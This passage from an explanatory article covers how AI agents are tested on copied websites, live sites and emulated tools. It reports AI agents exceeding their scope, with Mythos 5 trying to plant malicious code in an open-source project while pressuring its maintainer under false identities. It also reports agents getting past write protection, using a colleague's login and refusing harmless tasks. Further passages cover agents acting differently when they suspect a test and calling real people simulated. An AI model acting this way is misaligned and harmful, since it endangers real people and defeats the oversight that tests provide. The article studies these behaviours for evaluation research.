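Comparing two snapshots also misses a change that the agent later reverses, such as replacing a customer's delivery address and then restoring it. On a live shop, a parcel might have been sent to the wrong address in between. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead counts each unauthorised write in the record of the run, and reports how many occur in runs that otherwise count as successful. This count still misses an agent that reads one customer's address and reveals it to another, because nothing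 in the database changes. The tester would also have to check the agent's messages.

### What repeated runs can show

An exact reset lets a tester give two agents the same problem, but it also makes the problem easy to memorise. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a frontier model's successful runs and wrote a script that repeats the clicks and keystrokes regardless of what is on the screen. The script succeeded on 71.1% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 70.6% for the model. On MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks, the script succeeded on 41.5% and the model on 32.7%.

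The script can beat the model because it needs only one success per task. If the model succeeds at a task with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.3 and k = 10, this is about 97%. When every attempt starts from the same state and the same actions always have the same result, the script's expected success rate equals the model's average pass@k. Some developers report pass@k as a measure of ability, but in live use the first attempt counts, and an agent that refunds the right item on its tenth attempt may have refunded nine wrong ones first.

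D'Oro and colleagues say a sound test environment needs five properties. The evaluator should check success against the environment's internal state wherever it can. The applications should look and behave like real ones. An automatic check should confirm that each starting state makes the task possible, is consistent with the task and doesn't already contain the finished result. The environment should be self-contained and resettable. Finally, features such as its data, appearance and opening screen should vary independently. They rated ten earlier benchmarks and found that none had all five properties. By their rating, their own benchmark, DigiWorld, has all five. On DigiWorld, the script's success rate fell to 6.9%, while the model's was 45.7%.

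A tester can vary the starting state and still reset exactly, by saving many states and restoring whichever is needed. But each starting state needs checking. Gan and colleagues suspect that at least one of their tasks began with changes left over from the previous run.

Repeated runs from one saved state measure how reliably the agent solves that particular problem, given the randomness in its own choices. Testing whether it could manage with a different order or page layout takes runs from different starting states. Having few repetitions also leaves much uncertainty. If an agent succeeds five times out of five, the usual textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero, but the Wilson interval, which D'Oro and colleagues recommend, extends from about 57% to 100%.

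For a whole benchmark, the tester must also allow for similarities between tasks. An agent that can't operate a shop's search filter may fail every task that needs it, so ten such failures are not ten independent pieces of evidence. D'Oro and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling task types, starting states and runs within each application. They keep the set of applications fixed, so the resulting interval doesn't apply to other applications.

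Gan and colleagues ran each task only once per setup. With 25 steps, 34 tasks had a different outcome when the hints were added, 20 for the better and 14 for the worse. The net gain of six could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), and without repeated runs we can't tell how many of the 34 outcomes would have changed even without the hints.

### A wrong score from a perfect copy

More runs do not correct a faulty evaluator. If the reference answer is wrong, the evaluator rejects the right answer every time, and repetition only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Let p be the share of runs that truly succeed, β the share of those successes that the evaluator rejects, and α the share of true failures that it accepts. The measured success rate is then

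m = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

In the best of Gan and colleagues' setups, the true success rate p was 38.2% (63 of 165 runs), assuming the evaluator accepted no failures. The evaluator rejected 12 of the 63 successes, so β was 19% and the reported score m was 30.9%. If the websites had been perfect copies and the agent had the same true success rate on the live sites, the fidelity gap G would be zero, but the reported score would still be 7.3 points too low.

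In general, the difference between the measured score in the replica and the true success rate on the live site has two parts:

m_s − ψ_r = (m_s − ψ_s) + G

The first part is evaluator error, and the second is the fidelity gap between the true success rates ψ_s and ψ_r. A live test doesn't automatically separate them, because a tester who can't read the live site's database may have to use a different evaluator there, which has its own errors. The two parts can also cancel. If a replica is 7 percentage points easier than the live site and its evaluator undercounts success by 7 points, the replica's score will match live performance by accident, and fixing the evaluator will make the score a worse predictor of live performance.

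## How closely results on copied websites match results on live ones

Measuring the fidelity gap of a copied website requires running the same agent on the same tasks on both the copy and the live site. Few researchers have done this. Comparing screenshots of the two sites or counting how many of the copy's functions work is easier, but neither method measures how agents perform, and a copy can do well on one and badly on the other.

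### Similar pages, missing functions

Xie and colleagues measured both appearance and function on the five websites that both WebAnything and WebHarbor had copied. For appearance, they compared 14 pages with saved versions of the originals. Their simplest measure is

pixel similarity = 1 − MAE / 255

where MAE is the mean absolute difference between the colour values of matching pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255. Identical images score 1. WebAnything's copies averaged 0.92 and WebHarbor's 0.81.

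Even a score of 0.81 is weak evidence of a close match, because two mostly white pages with completely different text agree on most of their pixels. Measures that are more sensitive to content showed a wider difference. The averages were 0.79 and 0.63 on SSIM, which compares the structure of small image patches, and 0.85 and 0.26 on word overlap between copy and original. Three reviewers who didn't know which system had made each copy judged WebAnything's closer to the original on 12 pages and tied on the other two.

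Some of these figures are unreliable. The saved pages from Apple and ESPN had not displayed properly, though WebAnything still had a higher SSIM score without them, 0.81 to 0.69. The team also extracted the originals' text with JavaScript off and the copies' text with it on, which can distort the word overlap.

WebHarbor's copies passed 76.7% of the interaction tests, and WebAnything's passed 63.3%. Testers could run 23 of the 30 planned tests on WebHarbor's copies, and all passed. Few of the functions that WebAnything's copies had were faulty, but testers could run only 20 of the tests on them, of which 19 passed. WebAnything's copy of the Cambridge Dictionary, for instance, gives no clear message when someone searches for a word that doesn't exist, so an agent that misspells a word has no prompt to correct it. WebAnything's copy of LinkedIn also passed fewer interaction tests than one made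 by a third system, VeriEnv (six of nine against seven), although it looked slightly more like the original (0.96 against 0.94).

The team ran these tests only on the copies, so a pass shows only that a search or a form works, not that the copy responds as the live site would. For example, a copy with the wrong returns limit can still process a return. To find such an error, a tester would have to take the same steps on both sites under many conditions, and testing refunds this way would require paying for real orders.

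It is also hard to predict from either measure how much a difference will affect an agent. An agent that reads pages only as text is unaffected by wrong colours, but a missing button label could stop it completely.

### A paired test on three shops

Savadikar and colleagues used ShopArena to build a "twin" of each of three live online shops, and ran agents on both the twins and the originals. The twins use the live shops' product data, but their names, locations and contact details are made up. An additional agent checked that the twins matched the originals' appearance.

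The tasks fall into seven types. An agent might have to find a product by its exact title, apply a filter, or look up the returns policy, and the longest tasks combine several such steps. Because the shopping tasks end at the cart, the agents placed no orders with the live shops. GPT-5 judged the runs on both the copied and live sites, using the task, the URLs the agent had visited, and a record of its actions.

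The team tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each in two setups, one of which supplied screenshots as well as text. All three models had similar success rates on the live shops and the twins. The most detailed figures are for GPT-5, which attempted every task three times on each version of the shops. It succeeded in 72.7% of runs on the live shops and 72.4% on the twins, so the fidelity gap G was −0.3 percentage points. It averaged 13.1 steps on the live shops and 13.3 on the twins.

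| Type of task | Success on live shops (%) | Success on twins (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an exact product | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Find a substitute | 88.9 | 93.3 | +4.4 |
| Browse a collection | 80.0 | 77.8 | −2.2 |
| Apply a filter | 66.7 | 75.8 | +9.1 |
| Complete a long task | 60.4 | 55.6 | −4.8 |
| Look up the returns policy | 44.4 | 66.7 | +22.3 |
| Look up the shipping policy | 11.1 | 22.2 | +11.1 |

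The overall gap is so small partly because larger gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The twins were easier than the live sites for filtering and policy questions, which the researchers attribute to cleaner page code and shorter policy pages, but harder for long tasks. Ignoring direction, the seven gaps average 7.7 points. If the 22-point gap on policy questions is real, a company that wanted an agent mainly to answer questions about returns would have overestimated its performance by testing it on the twins. But that gap may rest on very few runs. All four policy figures are multiples of one ninth, as they would be if the agent had made nine attempts on each version of the sites. Two extra successes would then account for the whole gap.

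Across the seven types of task, success rates on the live shops and on the twins have a correlation of 0.954, so the types that are hard on the live shops are mostly also hard on the twins. The rates themselves could still differ, since adding 10 points to every rate on the twins would leave the correlation unchanged. The correlation also depends heavily on one type, shipping-policy lookup, which has by far the lowest success rate on both the live shops and the twins. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.87.

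In 26.8% of matched runs, GPT-5 succeeded on either the live shop or its twin and failed on the other, and the two cases were almost equally common. Savadikar and colleagues therefore caution that the twins are not exact replicas. That is surely true, but an agent's results also vary between attempts on the same site. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time would have different outcomes in 32% of paired attempts even if the two sites were identical. To find out how much of the 26.8% comes from the twins, one would have to compare it with how often repeated runs on the same live shop have different outcomes.

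GPT-5 also failed in similar ways on the live shops and the twins. The most common failure was missing a page address that the task required, at 40.0% on the live shops and 41.7% on the twins. This similarity is weaker evidence of the twins' accuracy than it appears, because the requirement comes from the evaluator, which is the same for both.

The experiment is good evidence that a generated copy can reproduce an agent's overall success rate, but it covers only three shops and a narrow range of tasks. None of the tasks involves a login, a payment or a return of goods, so the result doesn't show whether an agent that handles a refund correctly in a copy would also do so in a live shop. The result also applies only to copies with real product data. ShopArena's shops with invented products, which the team can share freely, have no live counterparts for a paired test. The live shops evidently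 let the agents in, which many sites do not. Most of the team works at Shopify, which has an interest in the method's success, so a repeat by an independent team that chose its own shops would make the result more convincing.

### Same ranking, different scores

Miyai and colleagues compared copied and live sites more loosely. Their benchmark, WebChoreArena, has 532 tedious tasks on WebArena's copied sites, such as adding up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum. They also wrote 70 tasks of this kind for live sites and tested three models on them.

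| Model | Success on copied sites, 532 tasks (%) | Success on live sites, 70 other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 5.7 |

The models rank in the same order on copied and live websites, but their scores differ. GPT-5 scored 16.9 points lower on the live sites than on the copies, and Gemini scored 12.5 points lower, while GPT-4o scored slightly higher.

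A ranking can survive such a change because an obstacle that affects all agents equally lowers their scores without changing their order. Suppose a share b of the live tasks are on sites that block every agent, and the other sites behave exactly like the copies. The live success rate is then

ψ_r = (1 − b) ψ_s

If b is one third, GPT-5's score would fall from 48.3% to 32.2% and Gemini's from 36.8% to 24.5%, both close to the scores in the table. Harder tasks could have lowered both scores in the same way, so this match doesn't show that a third of the sites blocked the agents. The agents' ranking can change if an obstacle affects some of them more than others. For example, an agent that fills in forms quickly enough to set off bot checks may do worse on live sites than a slower agent that it beat on the copies.

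The evidence that models rank the same on copied sites as on live ones is also weak. Three models can finish in only six orders, so two unrelated tests would produce the same order one time in six. The live scores correspond to 22 successes for GPT-5, 17 for Gemini and 4 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is clearly the weakest, but GPT-5's lead of five tasks over Gemini could easily be due to chance.

We can't read the drop in scores as a fidelity gap, because the live tasks were different from the tasks on the copies. Let C be the set of tasks on the copied sites and L the set on the live sites. The drop then has two parts:

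ψ_s(C) − ψ_r(L) = [ψ_s(C) − ψ_s(L)] + [ψ_s(L) − ψ_r(L)]

The first bracket is how much harder the live tasks would have been even on perfect copies of the live sites' pages and functions, and the second is the fidelity gap. For GPT-5 they add up to 16.9 points, but they can't be separated because nobody measured ψ_s(L), the score on the live tasks in a copy. The fidelity gap would be 6.9 points if the live tasks were 10 points harder, and 26.9 if they were 10 points easier.

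Eight students solved about half of a sample of WebChoreArena's tasks on the copies. Having the same students try the 70 live tasks would have given some idea of how difficult those were. Miyai and colleagues also found results on live sites hard to verify because the content changed so often, so scoring may account for part of the drop too.

### Benchmarks that run on live sites

Other studies test agents on live websites without a matching copy for comparison. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as making a purchase, booking an appointment or applying for a job, across 144 sites.

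To test such tasks without placing real orders, the researchers block the last step. A person first completes each task and identifies the final request, the message from the browser that would place the order or submit the form. When an agent attempts the task, a program captures the final request before it reaches the site and lets other traffic through. An evaluator then compares the captured request and the rest of the agent's run with the person's run. In a check on all 153 tasks, the program blocked the final request every time a person completed the task. It does not stop other harmful requests that an agent might send earlier, so the researchers excluded tasks with several irreversible steps. The method also can't show how the site would have responded to the final request, such as by rejecting the order, whereas a copied site can run the whole transaction.

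The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1%, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Every model failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks. Human reviewers passed similar shares, 34.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 8.5% of GPT-5.4's, so the use of Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the evaluator doesn't explain the low scores.

Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with the same models' much higher scores on benchmarks such as WebArena, and conclude that strong performance there does not transfer to everyday tasks on live sites. The live scores do show that these agents were unreliable at the tasks tested. But the tasks and agent software also differed between the two sets of scores, so the gap between them does not measure how closely results on copied sites match results on live ones.

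*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter even when both benchmarks use live websites. Developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. The paper introduced another live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites. The best of six agents, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks, as judged by people.

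One reason for the drop is that many WebVoyager tasks are easy. A simple agent that searches Google and opens one of the results solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also agreed poorly with human judgments. A drop of about 30 points between a copied benchmark and a live one could therefore occur even if the copied websites behaved exactly like the live ones.

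These scores are weak evidence of how well today's agents perform, because Operator's result is from 2025 and the eight models in ClawBench are also older than the current leaders. Newer models' scores on different tasks would be just as hard to compare.

### What copies leave out

Savadikar and colleagues acknowledge that their shops remove much of what makes live shops unpredictable, including changing stock, personalised pages and A/B tests, which show different versions of a site to different visitors. They treat a high score as evidence of ability under stable conditions. The table lists common omissions and how each could affect a score.

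| Feature of live sites | Usual state of a copy | Possible effect on the copy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups and banners | Few or none | Too high for an agent that can't close them |
| Bot checks | None | Too high for an agent that sites would block |
| Slow or failed loading | Pages load quickly | Too high for an agent that clicks too early or gives up |
| Changing prices, stock and layouts | Fixed until the next reset | Too high for an agent that has memorised the site |
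| Other people posting and buying | Only the agent is active | Too high for an agent that relies on an outdated page |
| Links to other sites and marketing pages | Removed | Too high for an agent that easily gets lost |
| Search engines and other outside help | Cut off | Too low for an agent that would use them |

Savadikar and colleagues compared seven live shops with three generated ones. Both kinds had about the same number of distinct page states, counting an open menu as a separate state, but the live shops averaged 314 transitions between states and the generated ones 188. From a typical state, an agent could move to 13 others in a live shop and 7.6 in a generated one. The team deliberately left external links and marketing pages out of the generated shops, so an agent has fewer ways to go wrong there. The live and generated shops were not matched pairs, so some of the difference may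 come from which shops were chosen.

Content on live websites changes quickly. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection based on real websites, and found that 47% could no longer be done or had outdated reference solutions. Pages can also vary with the visitor's location. When Xie and colleagues compared a weather site's live homepage with their copy, the live page showed the weather in Hong Kong and the copy showed the weather in New York. An agent asked for "today's forecast" would have to check the location on the live site, but the copy would always show the same city.

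Copies can include some obstacles, such as the cookie banner on the copy of ACCA's site, but that example doesn't show how many tasks the banner would make an agent fail. An agent can also do worse on a copy than on the live site. The simple search agent that succeeded on WebVoyager would fail on an isolated copy because it would have no Google to search.

All these comparisons change many features at once, so they can't show how much any single omission matters. A tester could measure the effect of a pop-up by adding one to a copy, changing nothing else, and running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. Copies suit this kind of experiment because the tester controls them completely. Savadikar and colleagues don't report such an experiment, although their shop specifications can be edited. Until someone runs one, testers won't know how many points to subtract for a feature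 that a copy omits.

### Blocked access or weak ability

An agent may score low on live sites because the sites blocked it, rather than because it lacks ability. Miyai and colleagues report that many live websites block agents for security reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that bot checks frequently stopped their agents, which typed unnaturally and didn't move the mouse as a person would. People had completed every task in the same recording setup, so the tasks were possible. ClawBench counts a run as a failure if a bot check stops the agent before it has done the required steps.

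The live success rate can be written as

ψ_r = a × q

where a is the share of tasks on which the site admits the agent and q is the agent's success rate on those tasks. If sites admit an agent for half of its tasks and it completes 66% of those, its live success rate is 33%. A copy without bot checks has an a of 1, so if its tasks are equally difficult and it reproduces everything else, the agent will score 66% there. The fidelity gap is then 33 points, even though the copy measures the agent's ability correctly.

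But blocked access explains only part of the low scores on live sites. Xue and colleagues excluded sites protected by CAPTCHAs, puzzles that check whether a visitor is human, and the best agent still failed 39% of the tasks. In ClawBench, GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs itself and made only 13 tool calls per task on average. With six of the eight models, many failures occurred at the final confirmation, which the agent reached but did not submit. Some agents refused harmless tasks because of their safety training. These causes are hard to separate completely from blocked access, because an agent may also give up after meeting a bot check.

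The relevant success rate depends on where the agent will work. A company that tests an agent for its own website can let it past the bot checks, so it needs q, the success rate once the agent is admitted, and a copy without bot checks is appropriate. Someone who wants an agent to book appointments on any website needs a × q, which also accounts for the times the agent is blocked. A copy that admits every agent will overstate this rate.

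Blocked runs on live sites can also make an agent look less harmful than it is. An agent that would have cancelled the wrong booking does no harm if a bot check stops it on the first page, so its measured harm rate is low. If the sites later stop blocking it, the rate may rise even though the agent hasn't changed. Testers on live sites should report blocked runs separately and calculate both success and harm rates from only the runs in which the agent got in.

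## When an agent recognises a stand-in, or mistakes a live system for one

A missing pop-up or bot check can change a test score whether or not the agent notices that the website is a copy. But a language-model agent may also notice the copy and act differently because of it. Most tested software can't do this. The search-and-rescue program described earlier responds to a sensor report in the same way whether a real sensor or a test program sent it. Some malware checks whether it is running on a test machine, but only because a programmer wrote the check. A language model's training text includes descriptions of simulations, software tests and AI safety experiments, so the model can connect an odd timestamp or an unlikely request with a test without being specially programmed to.

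### Simulation awareness and evaluation awareness

Suppose the agent that refunded the desk lamp reads that the customer's balance is $50, and ten calls later that it is $10. If the agent says the shop's software seems made up, it shows simulation awareness, a stated belief that the systems or people it is dealing with are simulated. If it says someone seems to be checking whether it will refund an item the customer never bought, it shows evaluation awareness, a stated belief that someone is testing its behaviour. An agent can show either without the other. In an openly artificial training exercise, it may say the network is simulated without suspecting that anyone is checking its honesty. In a live shop, it may correctly suspect that an employee has placed a real order to test it.

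Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that an agent's beliefs about its situation can bias the measured rate of bad behaviour in either direction. If the agent thinks its targets are simulated, it may do things to them that it would not do to real people, so the test overstates the live rate. The test understates the rate if the agent behaves better than usual, as it may when it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

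Either kind of awareness can also have the reverse effect. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control a simulated robot, one model reasoned that it was in a test and that it should perhaps refuse a hazardous pour. It then reasoned that it was probably expected to pour, and did so. An agent might also stop trying once it recognises a simulation, which would lower its rates of both success and harm.

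For all three open-weight models in *SayDo*, episodes with evaluation awareness were unsafe less often than episodes without it. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rates were 24% with awareness and 39% without. This doesn't prove that suspecting a test made the models more careful, because an obvious hazard could lead a model both to suspect a test and to refuse.

If awareness does change behaviour, its effect on a test result depends on how common it is. Let w be the share of test runs in which the agent takes the environment to be artificial, r_a its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and r_0 its rate in the others. The measured rate is

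h_s = w r_a + (1 − w) r_0

If the agent never makes this inference in live use, and otherwise behaves there as it does in the test, its live rate is r_0. The fidelity gap is then

G = w (r_a − r_0)

If an agent had DeepSeek's rates and recognised the test in a fifth of runs, G would be 0.2 × (24 − 39), or −3 percentage points, so the test would slightly understate the danger. If the agent recognised the test in every run, G would be −15 points.

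### What gives a stand-in away

Small errors are often enough for an agent to recognise a simulation. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that looked after a simulated crew. In early runs, all the equipment readings were zero because the plant had not yet run, and one agent reported that the simulation had not "ticked". Sensor timestamps counted up from zero, and crew members sometimes vanished briefly from their compartments. The researchers fixed these faults and had the plant run for 24 simulated hours before each test. In the 672 episodes they then analysed, words such as "simulation" occurred in only three of the agents' reports, and the agents did not claim to be in a simulation in any of the three. This result covers only the reports, where the agents had no particular reason to mention a suspicion.

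The task can also reveal a test, even when the software is perfect. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, separates test awareness caused by the task from that caused by the environment. The researchers collected records of ordinary coding work at the institute and had a language model re-create such sessions with emulated tools. If an agent suspects that a re-created session is a test, the cause is probably the environment, because somebody really set the task.

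### Petri and the realism win rate

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic published in 2025, uses a language model to make up the whole scenario. The tester gives this model, called the auditor, a short instruction, such as finding out whether an agent refunds items that the customer never bought. The auditor invents a shop, writes the customer's messages and emulates the refund tool. The agent under test, called the target, replies to the customer and calls the tools. The auditor can usually return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for various kinds of bad behaviour.

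Petri lets researchers try hundreds of situations they would never put a live agent in, but the scores depend heavily on what the auditor is given. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested coding agents for improper workarounds on impossible tasks, using four pairings of auditor and target. Giving the auditor the code of a real project lowered the average score for this behaviour from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another, on a scale from 1 to 10. The other two pairings scored near the bottom of the scale with or without the code. In the two pairings where the score fell, the judges also found the scenarios more realistic, so the targets may have behaved better because the test was more convincing. But the real code may also have limited the situations the auditor could invent.

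To measure how recognisable a test is, researchers use the realism win rate. They show a judge model a test transcript and a transcript of real use, and ask which is more realistic. Then

realism win rate = (pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript) / (all pairs)

A judge that can't tell the difference should pick the test transcript about half the time.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) raised this rate by making Petri's auditor revise everything it wrote. At each step, the auditor wrote four candidate messages or tool responses. A second copy of the target model pointed out what made each candidate look like part of a test, and the auditor revised it. The copy then compared the old and new versions and kept whichever looked more like real use. After two rounds, the four candidates were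 compared in pairs, and the target received the winner.

Across 149 scenarios, the realism win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The revised tests were still easy to recognise, since a rate of 26% means Sonnet 4.6 identified the real transcript in about three pairs out of four. The gain may be partly specific to the judge, because the same model criticised the tests, chose between versions and judged the result.

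Some of the remaining difference comes from the tasks. The real transcripts included everyday conversations with ChatGPT, and an opportunity for sabotage stands out next to these however good the emulation is. The researchers therefore also had Petri re-create 50 real coding sessions from their opening requests. With the tasks equally ordinary, the realism win rate was still below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 under the best single method, so the emulation itself must have been recognisable.

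Stated evaluation awareness fell for all four models, though GPT-5.5 had already shown very little. In a variant with eleven rounds of revision, the judge's average score for Sonnet 4.6's stated awareness fell from 13% to 2% of the maximum, while the realism win rate rose from 12% to 35%. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat stated awareness as a lower bound, because a model may suspect a test without saying so. They treat its ability to identify tests when asked as closer to an upper bound, because it may not have considered the question during the test. When the researchers ran Sonnet 4.6 inside real coding-agent software, with Petri still writing the tool responses, the realism win rate on coding scenarios rose from 9% to 21%, but stated awareness did not fall.

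The judges scored Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as behaving worse in the tests with revised messages and responses than in the original tests, and GPT-5.5 as behaving better. The worse scores could mean that the original tests understated those three models' bad behaviour, but the revisions also changed the situations. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour in the original tests consisted of drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing after a blunt order to drop the matter. The revised tests applied less pressure and gave the agent someone it could contact, so GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with that person instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused when a harmful request was obvious but often went along when the harm was part of routine work.

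### Continuing from real sessions

A tester can start from a real session instead of trying to make an invented one more convincing. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 sessions from a public collection of people's work with coding agents. For each test, a language model chose a natural point to cut the session, just after the agent had finished a reply. The model under test then took over as the agent, while an auditor played the user and simulated the tools for up to three exchanges. The judges read the whole transcript but scored only what happened after the cut.

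The auditor steered the sessions towards three situations. In the first, the user only asked questions, which tested whether the agent would edit files anyway. In the second, the agent's own login failed but it could access a colleague's. In the third, a file the agent needed to change was write-protected. There were 900 tests in total across three models.

On a sample of 90 tests, the continuations had a realism win rate of 42%, compared with 29% for tests of the same situations that Petri built from scratch. The original sessions scored 43% against other real sessions, so 43% is a better benchmark here than 50%. In 5 of the 900 tests the agent seemed unsure whether the situation was genuine, and in none did it say that someone was testing it. The same check flagged 1 of the 100 original sessions.

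The comparison favours the method because the judge read the real opening along with the emulated ending. The 90 tests also came from only ten sessions. Lim and Neo used a different judge and different real transcripts from Ahlqvist and colleagues, so their 42% isn't comparable with Sonnet 4.6's 26%. None of the tested agents were Claude models, but all the original ones were, so a tested agent might notice that it had not written the earlier replies. The check for awareness did not cover this.

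The tests still revealed bad behaviour, with the models getting around the write protection in 87 to 94% of cases. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against doing so, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 cases. The approach is better for testing everyday overreach of this kind than rare and dramatic misconduct, because few real sessions would naturally lead to such misconduct. In some tests, the agent never came across the colleague's login, so the absence of misuse in those tests isn't evidence of restraint.

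### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI ran a routine test of how well agents solve cybersecurity challenges. Each agent had to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had access to the live internet so that it could download tools. AISI had arranged for the developers' usual misuse filters to be off.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases little more than human vigilance prevented it.

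AISI's own mistakes contributed to the incident. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. However, agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it as intended.

Mythos 5 described the people it was acting against as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. They were real, so its belief that it was in a simulation was wrong. In its first report, AISI left open when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world.

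### Re-running the incident with emulated tools

In a November 2026 investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues tried to find out whether this false belief explained the attack. They could not let the agent continue on the live internet, so they used AISI's version of Petri to emulate the tools.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The investigators summarised Mythos 5's work up to just before it submitted the code. They removed words such as "persona" that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns with emulated tools or asked it directly about its situation. This let them change what the agent knew while keeping the rest of its situation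 the same.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The discrepancy between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real.

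The investigators also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, all in favour of a simulation. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In a few cases, Mythos 5 treated agreement between independent sources as a sign of a high-quality simulation. If a model treats both errors and consistency as signs of a simulation, making the environment more realistic won't change its conclusion.

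### How often models called the environment simulated

The investigators then built 100 new cybersecurity scenarios with emulated tools and ran eight models on them. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the share in which it stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (%) | Stated that tool results were fabricated (%) |
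|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Under 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | 89 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Under 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 24 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Under 10 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Under 10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Under 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Under 10 |

Models more often considered whether the internet services they reached were simulated. Most did so in a majority of runs, which is reasonable in a security exercise, since these often imitate real services. All the models except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and many transcripts contained both statements.

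Mythos 5 had by far the highest rate of attacks but rarely stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it's unlikely that most of its attacks happened because it had noticed the emulator. We can't tell whether the same is true of GPT-6 Astra. Its simulation awareness was so high that the investigators left it out of their main analysis of the July incident because they could not be confident in the results.

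Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, had already tried to make these scenarios more convincing to that model. They gave the auditor tools for computing values that the auditor tended to get wrong, such as file fingerprints, and instructed it to go back and correct any error the agent pointed out. GPT-6 Astra still found real faults, such as a bug in a simulated check that visitors were human, but it also reported faults that did not exist. In one case it miscounted a 64-character string as having 63 characters and concluded that the string was synthetic.

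The researchers suggest that GPT-6 Astra may have been citing the simulation to justify its behaviour, not to report its cause. It often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and sometimes attacked a target it had earlier called probably real. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks, adding one sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope reduced the most severe behaviour from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The environment was just as artificial with the extra sentence, so recognising the simulation did not by itself determine what the agent did. But the agent may have assumed that simulated targets were part of the exercise until the sentence ruled them out.

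The newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the models don't recognise as tests.

### Awareness that an agent does not state

Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs. When the investigators asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered in 45% of cases that the purpose was at least partly to test its conduct. The question may have prompted some of these answers, so we can't conclude that the model suspected a test during 45% of runs. If it did, discarding the 2% in which it mentioned the possibility would barely help, because it would have suspected a test in about 44% of the remaining runs.

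Testers see different amounts of reasoning from different models. In *SayDo*, the GPT models rarely returned any reasoning, and Claude Fable 5.2 provided only summaries, which contained no sign of evaluation awareness. A low rate of stated awareness may therefore mean only that the tester couldn't read the full reasoning.

Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on the models' reasoning and answers and that it is unclear how to check either. They suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that lets a model complete its task, but they lacked the information about training to test this. Their findings also come only from cybersecurity challenges and may not apply to other work.

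### Does bad behaviour in a recognised simulation count?

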